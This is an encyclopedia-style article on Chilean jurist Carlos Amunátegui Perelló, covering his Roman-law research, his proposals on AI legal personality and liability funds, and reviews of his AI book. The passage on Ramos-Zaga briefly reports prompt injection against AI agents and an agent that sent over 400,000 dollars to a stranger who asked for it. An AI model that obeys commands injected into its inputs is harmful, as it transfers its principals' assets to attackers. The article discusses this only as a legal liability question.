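# Carlos Amunátegui Perelló: Roman law scholar and writer on artificial intelligence law

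## Education, career and work in Roman law

Carlos Amunátegui Perelló is a full professor of law at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC) in Santiago. He specializes in Roman law and the modern private law that descends from it, which covers property, contracts, debts and inheritance. Since about 2019 he has also worked on the law of artificial intelligence and on neurorights, rights meant to protect brain activity and the data that devices collect from it. He took part in the constitutional reform that brought neurorights into Chilean law.

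He took his law degree at UC and his doctorate at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, according to the author's note to his article on that reform, *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* (2025). His publisher, Tirant lo Blanch of Valencia, says the doctorate was in patrimonial law, the part of private law that covers assets and debts rather than family status. The year of the doctorate and the subject of the thesis are undocumented. He was teaching Roman law at UC by 2006 and was a *profesor titular*, or full professor, by 2020.

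The publisher's biography also says he has been a visiting professor at Osaka and Columbia, without giving dates, and has written more than 150 articles and seven monographs on Roman and civil law, legal theory and new technologies. These totals date from March 2024 or earlier, because the International Bar Association used the same text that month to introduce him as a speaker at a Miami conference.

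### Roman law in a country with a civil code

In the first semester of 2022, UC taught Roman law to its first-year students in eight parallel classes, one of them Amunátegui's, according to the law faculty's *Programación 1° semestre 2022*. UC teaches so much Roman law because Chile belongs to the civil-law tradition, the family of legal systems built on codes that draw on Roman law.

Roman law reached those codes mainly through one book, the Digest. In 530 the emperor Justinian ordered a commission to collect the best writings of the Roman jurists, private experts whose opinions on disputed cases carried weight in court. Most of them had written between the first century BC and the third century AD. The commission cut their works into excerpts, sorted them by subject into fifty books, and finished in 533. Lawyers cite the Digest by book, title and fragment, so D.50.17.202 means book 50,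 title 17, fragment 202. Teachers in Bologna began lecturing on it around 1100, and for centuries university-trained lawyers in continental Europe learned law from it. When governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries set out to codify private law, the drafters used Roman concepts. English courts instead built the common law largely out of their own earlier decisions.

Andrés Bello, a jurist born in Venezuela, wrote Chile's Civil Code, which has been in force since 1857. The code's Roman origins still affect how cases are decided. For example, a person who agrees to buy a car in Santiago becomes its owner only after a separate act of delivery, the *tradición*, which is the Roman *traditio*. In France, whose code Bello also used, the contract alone is normally enough.

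A professor of Roman law in Chile teaches beginners the concepts of the code (obligation, possession, delivery, inheritance) in the setting where they first arose, before the students learn to apply them as articles. The professor's research can lean towards ancient history or towards the origin and meaning of the code's provisions, and Amunátegui has done both. His *La Doctrina Jurídica en Chile* (2016) is a short study of university education and of how the figure of the jurist emerged in Chile.

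### The powers of the paterfamilias

His largest historical project concerns the *paterfamilias*, the male head of a Roman household. Legitimate children stayed in their father's power (*patria potestas*) for as long as he lived, unless he released them, and in early law whatever they acquired belonged to him. By tradition, he could also put a child to death, sell a child, or hand over a child who had wronged somebody to the victim instead of paying compensation.

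In *El origen de los poderes del "paterfamilias" I* (2006), a study of more than a hundred journal pages, Amunátegui examines how far the powers of the paterfamilias really went. He limits the study to what he calls the archaic period, from the beginning of the Republic to the end of the war with Hannibal, because he considers the family traced through the male line to have been at its height then. At one point he calls the work "esta tesis" (this thesis), which may mean it grew out of his doctorate, but he does not say so.

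He found the field split between two theories. Pietro Bonfante, the Italian scholar who still dominates the subject, held that the family was originally a political unit, a small state with the father as its sovereign. On this view, the early city was something like a confederation of families. It dealt with relations between them but had no authority inside them, and it gained that authority gradually over many centuries, down to the end of the Principate (the early Empire). The rival school, Marxist in origin, denied that the state grew out of the family and saw both as products of how people made their living. In its account, clans held land in common while the Latins were semi-nomadic herders, and the father-headed family replaced the clan when farming became settled and land became private.

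Amunátegui adopts neither theory. He examines the words for kinship in the comedies of Plautus and Terence, among the oldest surviving Latin texts, and traces a shift in *familia* from an economic notion to one of kinship. He then reviews the recorded cases for each of the father's powers: to kill a child, to sell one, and to surrender one to the victim of the child's wrongdoing. He concludes that the city set legal limits on the father from at least the time of the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written law code (about 450 BC). For example, under a well-known rule in that code, a father who sold his son three times lost his power over him.

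Amunátegui declares his independence from the grand theories, but this result fits poorly with Bonfante's account. If public law already reached into the household in the fifth century BC, its slow advance there began much earlier than Bonfante allowed.

The sequel, Amunátegui Perelló (2007), deals with *manus*, the power of a husband over his wife. It covers marriages in which the wife never came under that power and compares the husband's rights with the father's, again through historical cases in which a husband punished his wife. In 2009 the Madrid publisher Dykinson published a 411-page monograph, *Origen de los poderes del paterfamilias*. It follows much the same plan and closes with a chapter on the position of the wife who was legally treated as her husband's daughter.

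The Hungarian scholar Tamás Nótári, in a 2010 review headed *Carlos Felipe Amunátegui Perelló*, concentrates on the father's power of life and death, where the dispute is sharpest. Roman writers describe fathers who tried their children at home before a council of relatives and friends. Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian of Rome, regarded this as household discipline rather than a court, with the father answerable only to his conscience. Edoardo Volterra added that a verdict at home did not protect the accused from prosecution by the state, and that a domestic court had no place once the state had a court for the crime. Wolfgang Kunkel answered that the Romans did not separate jurisdictions so strictly, since their public courts also overlapped. He also thought that the council's majority bound the father on the question of guilt. Amunátegui sides with those who give the domestic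 court legal weight, and he treats it as a limit on the father, who had to hold the hearing if he wanted to kill lawfully.

Much of the evidence comes from anecdotes and needs interpretation. Seneca tells of Lucius Tarius Rufus, whose son had plotted to kill him. Tarius called a council at his house, and the emperor Augustus attended as an ordinary member. Augustus asked for written votes so that nobody would simply follow his own, and swore before the votes were counted that he would accept no inheritance from Tarius. The son was only exiled and kept his allowance. Nótári, citing Amunátegui's treatment of the case, reasons that this care over the ballot would have been pointless if the father could have ignored the result.

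That inference is fair for the age of Augustus but weaker for the archaic centuries. Nótári's archaic example is Spurius Cassius, whose father is said to have tried, flogged and executed him at home in about 485 BC. But Livy, writing more than four hundred years later, also gives a version in which public officials prosecuted Cassius for treason before the people, and he thought that version more likely.

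The Digest, the obvious place to look for a legal institution, has almost nothing on the domestic court. Nótári argues that paternal power had shrunk to a right of discipline before Justinian's time, so the compilers cut material that no longer served a purpose. The omission is therefore weak evidence about early Rome. For this reason, he also values the book's method, in which Amunátegui draws legal history from authors who were not writing about law.

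A later article, *El trinomio "potestas manus mancipiumque"* (2013), examines a formula that Gaius, who wrote a textbook for law students in the second century AD, used to sum up the father's powers. Amunátegui traces the three terms to archaic Rome and connects them with the ways Romans of that period controlled goods. The article combines his work on the family with his training in patrimonial law, since he finds that power over people and power over things have a common history.

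### The commentary on Bello's Code

His main contribution to modern private law is a commentary on Book IV of the Chilean Civil Code, which he conceived and edited. He recruited the 42 contributors, all professors, from several universities. The commentary runs to more than 2,300 pages. Tirant lo Blanch dates it 2023, but the newspaper *El Mercurio* reported on it as a published book in November 2022.

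Book IV covers obligations and contracts, as well as liability for harm, so it contains the general rules a Chilean court would turn to if, say, a machine injured a passer-by. For each article, the contributors work out which sources Bello used and connect their findings with current doctrine and case law. The book's description calls this approach "historical-dogmatic".

It is surprising that nobody had done this before, given the code's reach. Amunátegui told Zúñiga, for the 2022 article *El Código de Bello no había sido foco de un análisis sistemático*, that Bello's text is also in force in Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador and Panama, and that it influenced Argentina and Brazil. Spain and Germany have detailed commentaries on their codes. Bello himself noted some of his sources in an 1853 draft and offered to complete the notes if people thought it important. Chilean jurists responded with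 what Amunátegui calls an eloquent silence. Several scholars later identified or sorted parts of the material. Luis Claro Solar wrote the general treatise closest to a full commentary, but left it unfinished in the part on obligations.

Amunátegui credits the groundwork to Alejandro Guzmán Brito, who spent his career reconstructing the history of the code's doctrines. According to Amunátegui, the new book adds the article-by-article analysis and the link to present law.

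### The move into technology

The earliest dated evidence of Amunátegui's interest in AI is *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (2019), the syllabus for an optional master's course he taught at Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. The newest item on its reading list is also from 2019. The course began with the old idea of a thinking machine, then covered programs that follow written rules, neural networks and machine learning. It then turned to familiar private law topics, including mandate, representation and consent, liability for acts, and intellectual property. Mandate, the contract by which one person undertakes to act for another, has its own title in the Digest. The course ended with how automation might affect lawyers' work, from drafting documents to predicting outcomes.

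The faculty had a Law, Science and Technology programme by 2019, when it appeared in the contents of the Derecho UC magazine. Amunátegui was a member at least in 2021, when Derecho UC's *Memoria Derecho 2021* named Raúl Madrid as director. The programme was still active in 2024, according to Derecho UC's *Memoria de Derecho 2024*.

His first book on the subject, *Arcana Technicae*, soon followed. Tirant lo Blanch lists it under 21 April 2020, while Balmaceda Hoyos (2026), in *Book review*, dates it 2021. On 3 September 2020 he signed a newspaper article, *Consciencia, personalidad e Inteligencia Artificial*, as full professor in the programme. He therefore took up the subject in 2019 and 2020, after well over a decade of publishing on Rome and before ChatGPT made it fashionable among lawyers.

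Amunátegui's reasons for turning to AI law are undocumented, but his newspaper article shows how he applied ideas from Roman law to it. He complains there that lawyers are obsessed with definitions and that debates on regulating AI get stuck on what intelligence is. He cites D.50.17.202, where the jurist Javolenus warns that every definition in civil law is dangerous. He argues that the law long managed without relying on definitions, which came from Greek philosophy and became central only in early modern Europe. Where lawyers cannot define something, he says, they should start from cases and use existing legal material to develop rules, concepts and principles. He had used much the same method in his work on the Roman father, examining the cases on each of the father's powers and setting aside grand theories. He also asks who is responsible for the contracts and the harm of entities that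 have no will, and tentatively suggests a legal status for them.

He continued to teach Roman law. Derecho UC's *Formulario de condiciones y evaluaciones del curso* (2023) lists him as teaching Roman Law I on Monday and Wednesday mornings from March to June 2023. The Universidad de Burgos reports, without giving a date, that on a visit to Spain he gave doctoral students and staff a seminar on generative AI and copyright, and lectured to undergraduates on liberty and property. He had spoken there on neurorights the year before. He was still a full professor at UC in the second half of 2025, when his article on the Chilean reform came out.

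## Legal status and responsibility of AI systems

In a short newspaper article from September 2020, Amunátegui proposed a legal status for AI systems in one sentence. Most of the article before that sentence explains why a lawyer may propose this without first settling what intelligence is.

### The argument of 2020

Amunátegui points out that nobody can define even natural intelligence, but death and humanity are also hard to define, and the law attaches serious consequences to both. He cites Javolenus's warning that every definition in civil law is dangerous (D.50.17.202), but leaves out the reason Javolenus gives, which is that few definitions cannot be overturned. The fragment belongs to a collection of legal rules at the end of the Digest, where *definitio* probably covers any general statement of law, not just the meaning of a word, so the warning would also apply to new rules on AI.

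His advice to build rules from cases has better support at the opening of the same title of the Digest, where the jurist Paul says that the rule comes from the law, not the law from the rule.

Amunátegui then identifies the important legal questions that arise because machines now make decisions without having a will. He asks what effect a contract has if an entity without a will concluded it, who is responsible for harm caused by an entity incapable of fault or intent, and who is responsible when an algorithm discriminates arbitrarily. These questions are difficult for a civil-law system, in which contracts rest on consent and the duty to pay for harm usually rests on fault.

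He thinks the law can answer these questions even where philosophy and science cannot, because its purpose is to build a just social order. He does not find it far-fetched to give such an AI system a status like that of a company or an unaccepted inheritance (*herencia yacente*, in Latin *hereditas iacens*), so that financial liability for its acts falls on a stable fund. He adds that he is not talking about fundamental rights.

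### Companies and estates without an owner

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, own assets and owe debts. Article 545 of Chile's Civil Code defines a legal person as a fictitious person that can exercise rights, take on civil obligations and be represented in and out of court (quoted in Jaramillo Charles, Micheli Basualto and Zurita Torres, 2024). A company is the usual example. Its creditors can take the company's assets, but normally not its shareholders' assets.

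A *hereditas iacens* is an estate between the owner's death and an heir's acceptance. In Rome, an heir from outside the household had to accept the inheritance, and until then the property had no owner. But the dead person's debts remained, and the estate's slaves went on making contracts. The jurists solved such problems one at a time. Florentinus, for example, let a creditor take a guarantor for a dead debtor before any heir had accepted, because the estate stands in for a person, as a town or a partnership does (D.46.1.22). Bello kept this rule in article 2346 of his code, which allows a guarantee for a legal person and for a *herencia yacente*. Amunátegui's pairing of legal persons with the *hereditas iacens* thus goes back to the second century AD, and it survives in Book IV of the code, for which he edited the commentary.

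An unclaimed estate is a more interesting comparison than a company, because a company has people running it and an unclaimed estate may have only a caretaker. The law can still attach debts to the estate, even though no owner is making decisions for it. But an estate starts with whatever the dead person left, whereas an AI agent starts with nothing, so somebody has to put money in. An AI agent also has no heir. An estate normally stops being ownerless when an heir accepts it, and by default the heir then owes all its debts, even those the estate is too small to cover, though a modern heir can limit this by accepting with an inventory.

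### A fund of 10 million and a loss of 14 million

Amunátegui gives no figures, so the following example is invented. A travel agency in Santiago uses an AI agent to update its website, and the law requires the agent to have a fund of 10 million pesos. The agent wrongly announces that a hotel has closed. The hotel, which has no contract with the agency, loses 14 million pesos in bookings.

The fund gives the hotel one defendant and lets it collect 10 million by showing that the agent caused the loss. Otherwise, the hotel would generally have to prove that the agency, the model's developer or somebody else was careless.

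This works only if the legislator also imposes strict liability, a duty to pay whether or not anyone was at fault. An agent incapable of fault would owe nothing under a fault-based system, however much money was in its fund. But a legislator willing to impose strict liability could impose it on the travel agency directly, and the hotel could then claim the whole 14 million.

The fund still protects the 10 million from the agency's other creditors if the agency goes bankrupt. But a fund modelled on a company also caps the debt, so the hotel bears the missing 4 million. If the law fully followed the estate model, someone, most obviously the agency, would take over the agent's debts as an heir does. Amunátegui mentions the two models together, but by default they place the shortfall on different parties.

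### Does the fund shield makers and users?

In *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial*, Pérez Escolar (2025) argues that whoever profits from an activity should answer for the harm it causes. Her main objection to giving robots legal personality is that it would let the programmer, manufacturer or user escape that responsibility.

The cap also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the mistake about the hotel has a 50% chance of happening and a safeguard costing 6 million pesos would prevent it. An agency that would owe the full 14 million expects to lose 7 million, so it buys the safeguard. If its loss is capped at the 10 million in the fund, it expects to lose 5 million, so it does not buy the safeguard.

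Minimum capital only partly solves this. The legislator can set the figure higher, but one large claim empties the fund, and the next victim gets nothing unless somebody has to refill it. Compulsory insurance works better, because a policy for 20 million would cover the hotel's whole loss, and if the insurer priced the risk accurately, the agency would have a reason to reduce it. But insurance does not require legal personality. Many countries require car owners to insure without making the car a legal person. Pérez Escolar herself accepts compulsory insurance as an addition to ordinary product liability.

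The closest current counterpart to the 2020 proposal comes from Peru. *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma* (Ramos-Zaga, 2026) does not cite Amunátegui, but it supplies much of the detail missing from the newspaper article. Under Ramos-Zaga's scheme, whoever deploys an agent that can alter other people's assets without human intervention must pay into a separate fund and take out insurance. The fund's size depends on what the agent can access and how many outsiders it deals with. A human representative manages the fund. Once it runs out, the model's provider and the deployer may have to pay the rest, according to their part in causing the damage.

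Ramos-Zaga's answer to the shield objection is this remaining liability, which is a considerable improvement but leaves a gap. The provider pays the rest only if it documented the model's limits badly or the model was unusually easy to manipulate, and the deployer pays only if it left out available safeguards. If both behaved properly and the insurance was too small, the hotel would still not recover its full 4 million. He also excludes harm to fundamental rights from the fund, which leaves much of Amunátegui's question about discrimination to the general law. Compensation would not fully address discrimination anyway, since paying one rejected applicant does not stop the system from rejecting the next.

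Ramos-Zaga uses the *peculium* as a Roman model. This was a fund that a slave managed but the master legally owned, and people who traded with the slave could sue the master up to its value. The model fits Amunátegui's question about contracts well, but it fits harm less well because the *peculium* covered business debts. When a slave did wrong, the master had to pay or hand the slave over, the same choice a father had when his child did wrong.

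### The case against robot personality

Several Spanish scholars think legal personality for robots is unnecessary. Méndez Serrano (2024), in *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*, calls the need for it a fallacy and thinks existing law is very likely sufficient. Pérez Escolar adds that legislators created legal personality as an exception, for needs that individuals could not meet alone, such as pooling money for business or charity, and she sees no comparable need in the case of robots. The European Parliament raised the idea of electronic personality in a February 2017 resolution, but the European Union dropped it and in 2024 extended its product liability rules to software, including AI.

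Pérez García (2026) makes a lighter version of the objection in *Personalidad jurídica e inteligencia artificial*. He concedes that the law can treat anything as a person. Doing so makes it clear whom to sue, but so would giving personality to a coconut palm that drops its fruit on passers-by, and nobody would find that useful. The comparison is mostly fair, because neither a palm nor an AI agent can compensate a victim if it has no money. The compensation comes from the compulsory payment into the fund.

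Ramos-Zaga challenges the claim that existing law is enough. Language models process their owner's instructions and text from strangers in the same stream, so a stranger can slip in commands, which is called prompt injection. He cites research in which these attacks succeeded 50 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the system. No current design removes this weakness without making the agent useless, so he doubts that a court would call it a defect, which product liability requires. He also reports that an agent built to handle cryptocurrency sent more than 400,000 dollars to a stranger who had asked for money on a social network. Amunátegui's question about harm without fault, largely theoretical in 2020, now has practical importance.

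Chile also cannot rely as readily on the European answer, because it has no general strict liability for defective products. That is a good reason to reform its liability law, but a weaker reason to create a new kind of legal person, since strict liability for deployers with compulsory insurance would achieve most of the same results. The separate fund is most useful when the deployer is insolvent or has disappeared, provided that someone had to fill it before the agent went into use.

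Some opponents argue from history instead. Rojo Gallego-Burín (2020) compares robots with Roman slaves and concludes that electronic personality conflicts with the historical foundations of the legal system. Pérez Escolar thinks the comparison is misleading, because Roman law softened its treatment of slaves as things because they were human. This is a good argument against modelling AI on slavery, but it does not apply to the *hereditas iacens*, a fund to which the Romans attached debts without pretending it was human.

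### Consciousness and fundamental rights

Amunátegui's separate reason for denying fundamental rights to AI is that algorithms do not suffer. Protection equivalent to human rights, he writes, is usually justified by a being's capacity to experience the world and to suffer. His example is Tay, a Microsoft program that posted on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within hours, after it had posted messages admiring Hitler and sexually propositioning users. In his view, there was no obstacle to silencing Tay, whereas people would have had to tolerate such outbursts from a human being.

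He also dismisses the idea that consciousness will appear once a neural network has enough interactions, calling it a form of magical thinking. If the claim is about size alone, he is right to reject it. The cerebellum contains most of the neurons in the human brain, yet people born without one are conscious, so consciousness cannot depend simply on the number of neurons. But many who take machine consciousness seriously base their arguments on how a system is organised, and he does not discuss that view.

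His supporting arguments are weaker. He says that trees apparently have forms of consciousness without neural networks, but this would show that neural networks are unnecessary for consciousness, not that they are insufficient for it. He also argues that people are unlikely to reproduce artificially something they do not understand, but brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew about yeast. If nobody knows what consciousness is, it is also hard to be sure that a given machine lacks it.

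The denial of rights depends on his premise that algorithms do not suffer, which he asserts without much argument, and not on the remark about network size. If a future system could suffer, his own criterion would count in favour of protecting it. The fund would be unaffected, because companies and estates can hold assets without feeling anything. However, courts in many countries, including Chile, also give companies some constitutional protection, for example of their property, although companies cannot suffer. A law that gave AI agents a similar status would have to specify which of those guarantees came with it.

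In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional persons, which the law creates, from persons such as human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they are. They call this recognition legal identity, and under international law it brings basic rights such as life and freedom from slavery. They point out that when a river receives legal personality, the person is strictly an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. By the same reasoning, the person in Amunátegui's proposal would be the fund and its managers, and the algorithm would remain a thing.

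Alexander and colleagues think that today's difficult liability cases may be manageable while AI systems remain things. They expect more trouble from some future systems, such as when people want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance. A fund for paying damages would do little to resolve such cases. Amunátegui's criterion of suffering would bear on whether such a system deserved rights of its own, but he does not say how a court could test for suffering.

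### What he wrote later

In *Producciones de agentes artificiales*, an article on works made by AI, Amunátegui Perelló (2021) states that artificial agents are currently things, with no attribute of personality. This is compatible with his 2020 proposal because he is describing the law in force. He notes that there are quite a few arguments for giving artificial agents a status of their own and mentions the European Parliament's resolution, but he neither repeats nor withdraws his proposal. He also traces the strict division between persons and things to the nineteenth-century German jurist Savigny and observes that in Roman law *persona* did not mean a holder of rights. This weakens the historical objection to robot personality, since the division that AI is supposed to threaten is much younger than Roman law.

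In his 2025 article on neurorights, Amunátegui Perelló writes that natural and artificial neural networks are fundamentally similar in that both process signals, but he adds that the 1943 model behind artificial networks is too simple to describe the nervous system. The comparison makes a fuller argument about suffering more desirable than it was in 2020, although it does not commit him to the view that machines can be conscious.

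In the 2021 article, Amunátegui Perelló classes what an agent produces as its fruits, the legal term for what a thing yields, like the crop of a field. These fruits belong to the agent's owner or to whoever rents it. He compares agents with Roman slaves, whose work also produced fruits. Combined with a capped fund, this rule would let the travel agency keep everything its agent earned while the hotel bore any loss above 10 million. A legislator adopting both ideas could require part of the agent's earnings to go into the fund before the owner took the rest.

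## The book Arcana Technicae and its reception

*Arcana Technicae: El derecho y la inteligencia artificial* is Amunátegui's introduction to AI for lawyers. The Latin means roughly "secrets of technology". The 128-page book has three chapters, which cover how AI works, the legal problems it raises, and the future of the legal profession. This account of its contents comes from a review that Balmaceda Hoyos, a researcher at the University of Galway, published in June 2026 in SCRIPTed, an Edinburgh-based law and technology journal.

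*Arcana Technicae* almost certainly came out in April 2020, the date given by Tirant lo Blanch. The review dates it to 2021, but the reading list for Amunátegui's doctoral course, in RamosUC's *DDE3153 Derecho e Inteligencia Artificial*, also gives 2020. The book appeared about five weeks before OpenAI presented GPT-3, the first language model that could write passable newspaper articles.

### Bias and opacity

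The first chapter starts with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which gave the field its name, and follows the cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment since then. It explains expert systems, which apply rules that people write, and neural networks, which learn from examples. Amunátegui says that neural networks cannot abstract or manipulate concepts.

He treats bias and opacity as the two main problems. An algorithm is biased when its output systematically treats some people unfairly. His doctoral reading list includes a well-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

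Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given result. It can be technical, because a neural network's output depends on a huge number of learned numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a reason. It can also be commercial, when the developer keeps the method secret.

Amunátegui looks for solutions in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. When nobody can explain a system's results, the guidelines suggest other measures, such as keeping records of how the system was built and opening it to audit. These measures work fairly well against bias. Buolamwini and Gebru only had to compare the programs' error rates and did not need to know how the programs worked. But a rejected applicant cannot learn from an audit why the system rejected her. Balmaceda Hoyos would have liked the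 chapter to say more about how far a system's results can be explained, and courts need to know this.

### State v Loomis

The second chapter, which Balmaceda Hoyos considers the heart of the book, discusses *State v Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses a questionnaire and the defendant's criminal record to compare the defendant with groups of earlier offenders. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

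The developer treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed his answers. He argued that this denied him due process, because he could not check the accuracy of information used to sentence him. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that the program took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had been able to check the answers that went into the program, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that any report including a score must warn them that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, and that studies suggest such programs overrate the risk of minority offenders.

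Amunátegui contrasts the case with voluntary fairness policies at Google and Amazon. He concludes that automated decisions in general need human oversight and adequate governance. That is sensible, but it would have done little for Loomis, who already had a human judge. Loomis had no means of challenging the score, and the judge could not tell from a general warning how far to discount it. Publishing the formula would have helped him considerably, since COMPAS was opaque mainly because of commercial secrecy, but a defendant would gain much less from seeing the weights of a large neural network.

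The company policies raise a different problem, because "fair" can have incompatible meanings. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 24% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

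Both sides could be right. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The score means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a high rating. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, whose 2016 paper is also on Amunátegui's reading list, proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both kinds of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. A company that promises fairness must therefore choose between them. Balmaceda Hoyos complains that the book describes the corporate policies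 without examining how companies put fairness into practice, and much of such an examination would concern this choice.

### Works made by AI

The same chapter deals with contracts, liability, intellectual property and the possible legal personality of algorithms. Later in 2020, Amunátegui proposed a separate fund for algorithms. His 2021 article on works made by AI gives his views on intellectual property in more detail.

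Amunátegui Perelló takes the category of fruits from the Civil Code and traces its definition to the Roman jurist Ulpian (D.7.1.9.pr). Under this category, an AI agent's output belongs to the agent's owner or renter. If an agent makes a financial forecast, the forecast is a natural fruit and the price a client pays for it is a civil fruit, like the rent from a house. His Roman law training is useful here because the existing category gives the owner of an AI system clear title to its output without new legislation.

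It is harder to say who holds the copyright in a work made by AI. The United States Copyright Office registers only works by humans. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Chile's Law 17.336 seems to assume a human author, but it presumes that the author's rights in a computer program made on commission pass to the client. Amunátegui Perelló argues that an image, text or piece of music made by an AI agent can be expressed in source code and so counts as a program. In his view, the agent makes it on commission for the user, who therefore gets the copyright.

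This argument is ingenious but goes too far. He accepts that a novel typed on a computer, or his own article, is also a program in this sense. The special rule would then cover almost everything people write today, and a novelist working on commission would lose the copyright to the client by default. The rule also transfers rights that an author already has, and an AI agent has none to transfer because he himself classes it as a thing.

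He limits the user's protection to economic rights, such as the right to sell copies. He excludes moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author, because in his view they protect something personal to human beings. He also warns that if AI works get no protection, people will pass them off as their own. He thinks this already happens with patents, and cites a report that Siemens could not seek patents on several inventions made by AI. His solution addresses a real danger but removes only the financial motive for lying, so an illustrator who wants the credit would still have a reason to hide the use of AI.

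He returned to copyright after ChatGPT appeared, in his seminar on generative AI at the Universidad de Burgos. By then people were also disputing whether companies may train their models on protected works without permission, which the 2021 article does not cover.

### Automated justice and legal education

The third chapter surveys the automation of notarial work, registries, archives and contract drafting. Amunátegui pays particular attention to online dispute resolution, in which the parties settle a claim through a website, as buyers and sellers do on eBay. He accepts that this can be efficient without being unfair, but he does not equate efficiency with justice. He insists that any digital procedure must be transparent and allow an appeal. An appeal is of little use without transparency, because a buyer told only "claim rejected" has no reasons to contest. Appeals must also be cheap,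 or nobody will bring them over small purchases.

He then discusses software that predicts court decisions, from the statistical models of the 1970s to current products, including one from his own publisher. As an example of resistance, he cites a French law of March 2019 that forbids anyone to reuse judges' identity data to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. A company may still estimate the chances of a dismissal claim from its facts, but it may not tell clients that a particular judge tends to favour employers.

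The French ban protects judges in civil and administrative courts as well as criminal ones, although Balmaceda Hoyos describes it as a restriction in criminal matters. Criminal law only supplies the penalties. The ban shields judges from pressure, but it could also hinder research into bias, which concerns Amunátegui. Researchers who compared the decisions of named French judges to look for discrimination, as Buolamwini and Gebru compared facial analysis programs, could be committing a crime.

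Amunátegui asks whether current legal education is obsolete. He expects machines to do much of the drafting and reviewing of contracts, while people continue to frame the legal problem and evaluate the output. Law schools should therefore spend less time on memorising doctrine and more on analysis and ethics. Roman law, his own subject, could serve such a curriculum well, because in much of the Digest jurists work out what legal question a set of facts raises.

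### What depends on the limits of AI in 2020

Amunátegui's claim that neural networks cannot manipulate concepts was defensible in early 2020 but is now false. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying them together, doing this in every possible way, and adding up the results. The AI systems proved that, as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed outgrows every polynomial, such as the square or cube of the grid's size. Trying out examples is not enough to prove this, because a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody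 has thought of. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

The advice on legal education is weakened most. Amunátegui reserves framing and evaluation for people because these tasks need judgment, ethical reflection and conceptual abstraction, which he thought machines lacked. Legal practice differs from mathematics because clients leave things out and witnesses disagree, but a lack of abstraction can no longer be the reason to reserve these tasks for people. Responsibility is a better reason, because a lawyer answers to the client and the court for bad advice, whoever or whatever drafted it, and so has to be able to check it. This supports teaching analysis, but also having students memorise some doctrine, because a student who does not know the rule will not notice when a model gets it wrong.

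Human oversight also becomes less reliable, since a supervisor may be unable to follow the work of a more capable system. That strengthens the case for records, audits and appeals.

Most of his other conclusions still hold. A model that proves theorems can still learn prejudice from its data, and its results may be no easier to explain. The rule on fruits applies however capable the agent is. His denial of moral rights depends on the personal character of authorship, so better output does not affect it. The proposed fund is, if anything, more useful for more capable agents.

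### The review of 2026

Balmaceda Hoyos is more favourable than his individual criticisms might suggest. He finds the Roman law analogies for liability and ownership particularly engaging because they place AI within the gradual development of law instead of treating it as a break. The argument about fruits supports his praise of the ownership analogies. The Roman material helps much less with the copyright argument, which relies on the wording of a modern statute.

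His main criticism is that the book is too short to go deep. Some passages only describe, and the book engages little with rival positions, especially critical studies of algorithms and feminist legal theory. Amunátegui probably did not leave these out through ignorance, since the doctoral reading list in RamosUC includes Safiya Noble on racism in search engines, Virginia Eubanks on automated welfare decisions and Frank Pasquale on secret algorithms. But that list does not help readers of the book. The review appeared six years after the book, yet it repeats the book's claims about the limits of machines without questioning them.

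Balmaceda Hoyos also wants more on Latin America, and suggests that a new edition cover Argentina and China, where courts already use AI. Chile could now provide material too. He places its AI bill in the first constitutional stage, but the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile places it in the second, in the Senate. The government submitted a replacement text on 4 December 2026. According to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026), it would allow AI without prior authorisation and leave penalties to other laws. CNN Chile's *¿SentencIA?* (2026) reported that in October a signed judgment of the Santiago Court of Appeals was found to contain instructions for an AI to write its reasoning in at most 750 words, with the choice between granting and rejecting the claim still in brackets.

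## Neurorights in Chile: his role and his analysis

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity, and the information drawn from it, in its constitution. Amunátegui helped design this reform and the bill meant to implement it, according to *Carlos Amunátegui Perelló*, a biography from his publisher, Tirant. He has explained and defended both in articles published in 2022, 2024 and 2025.

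### His part in the reform
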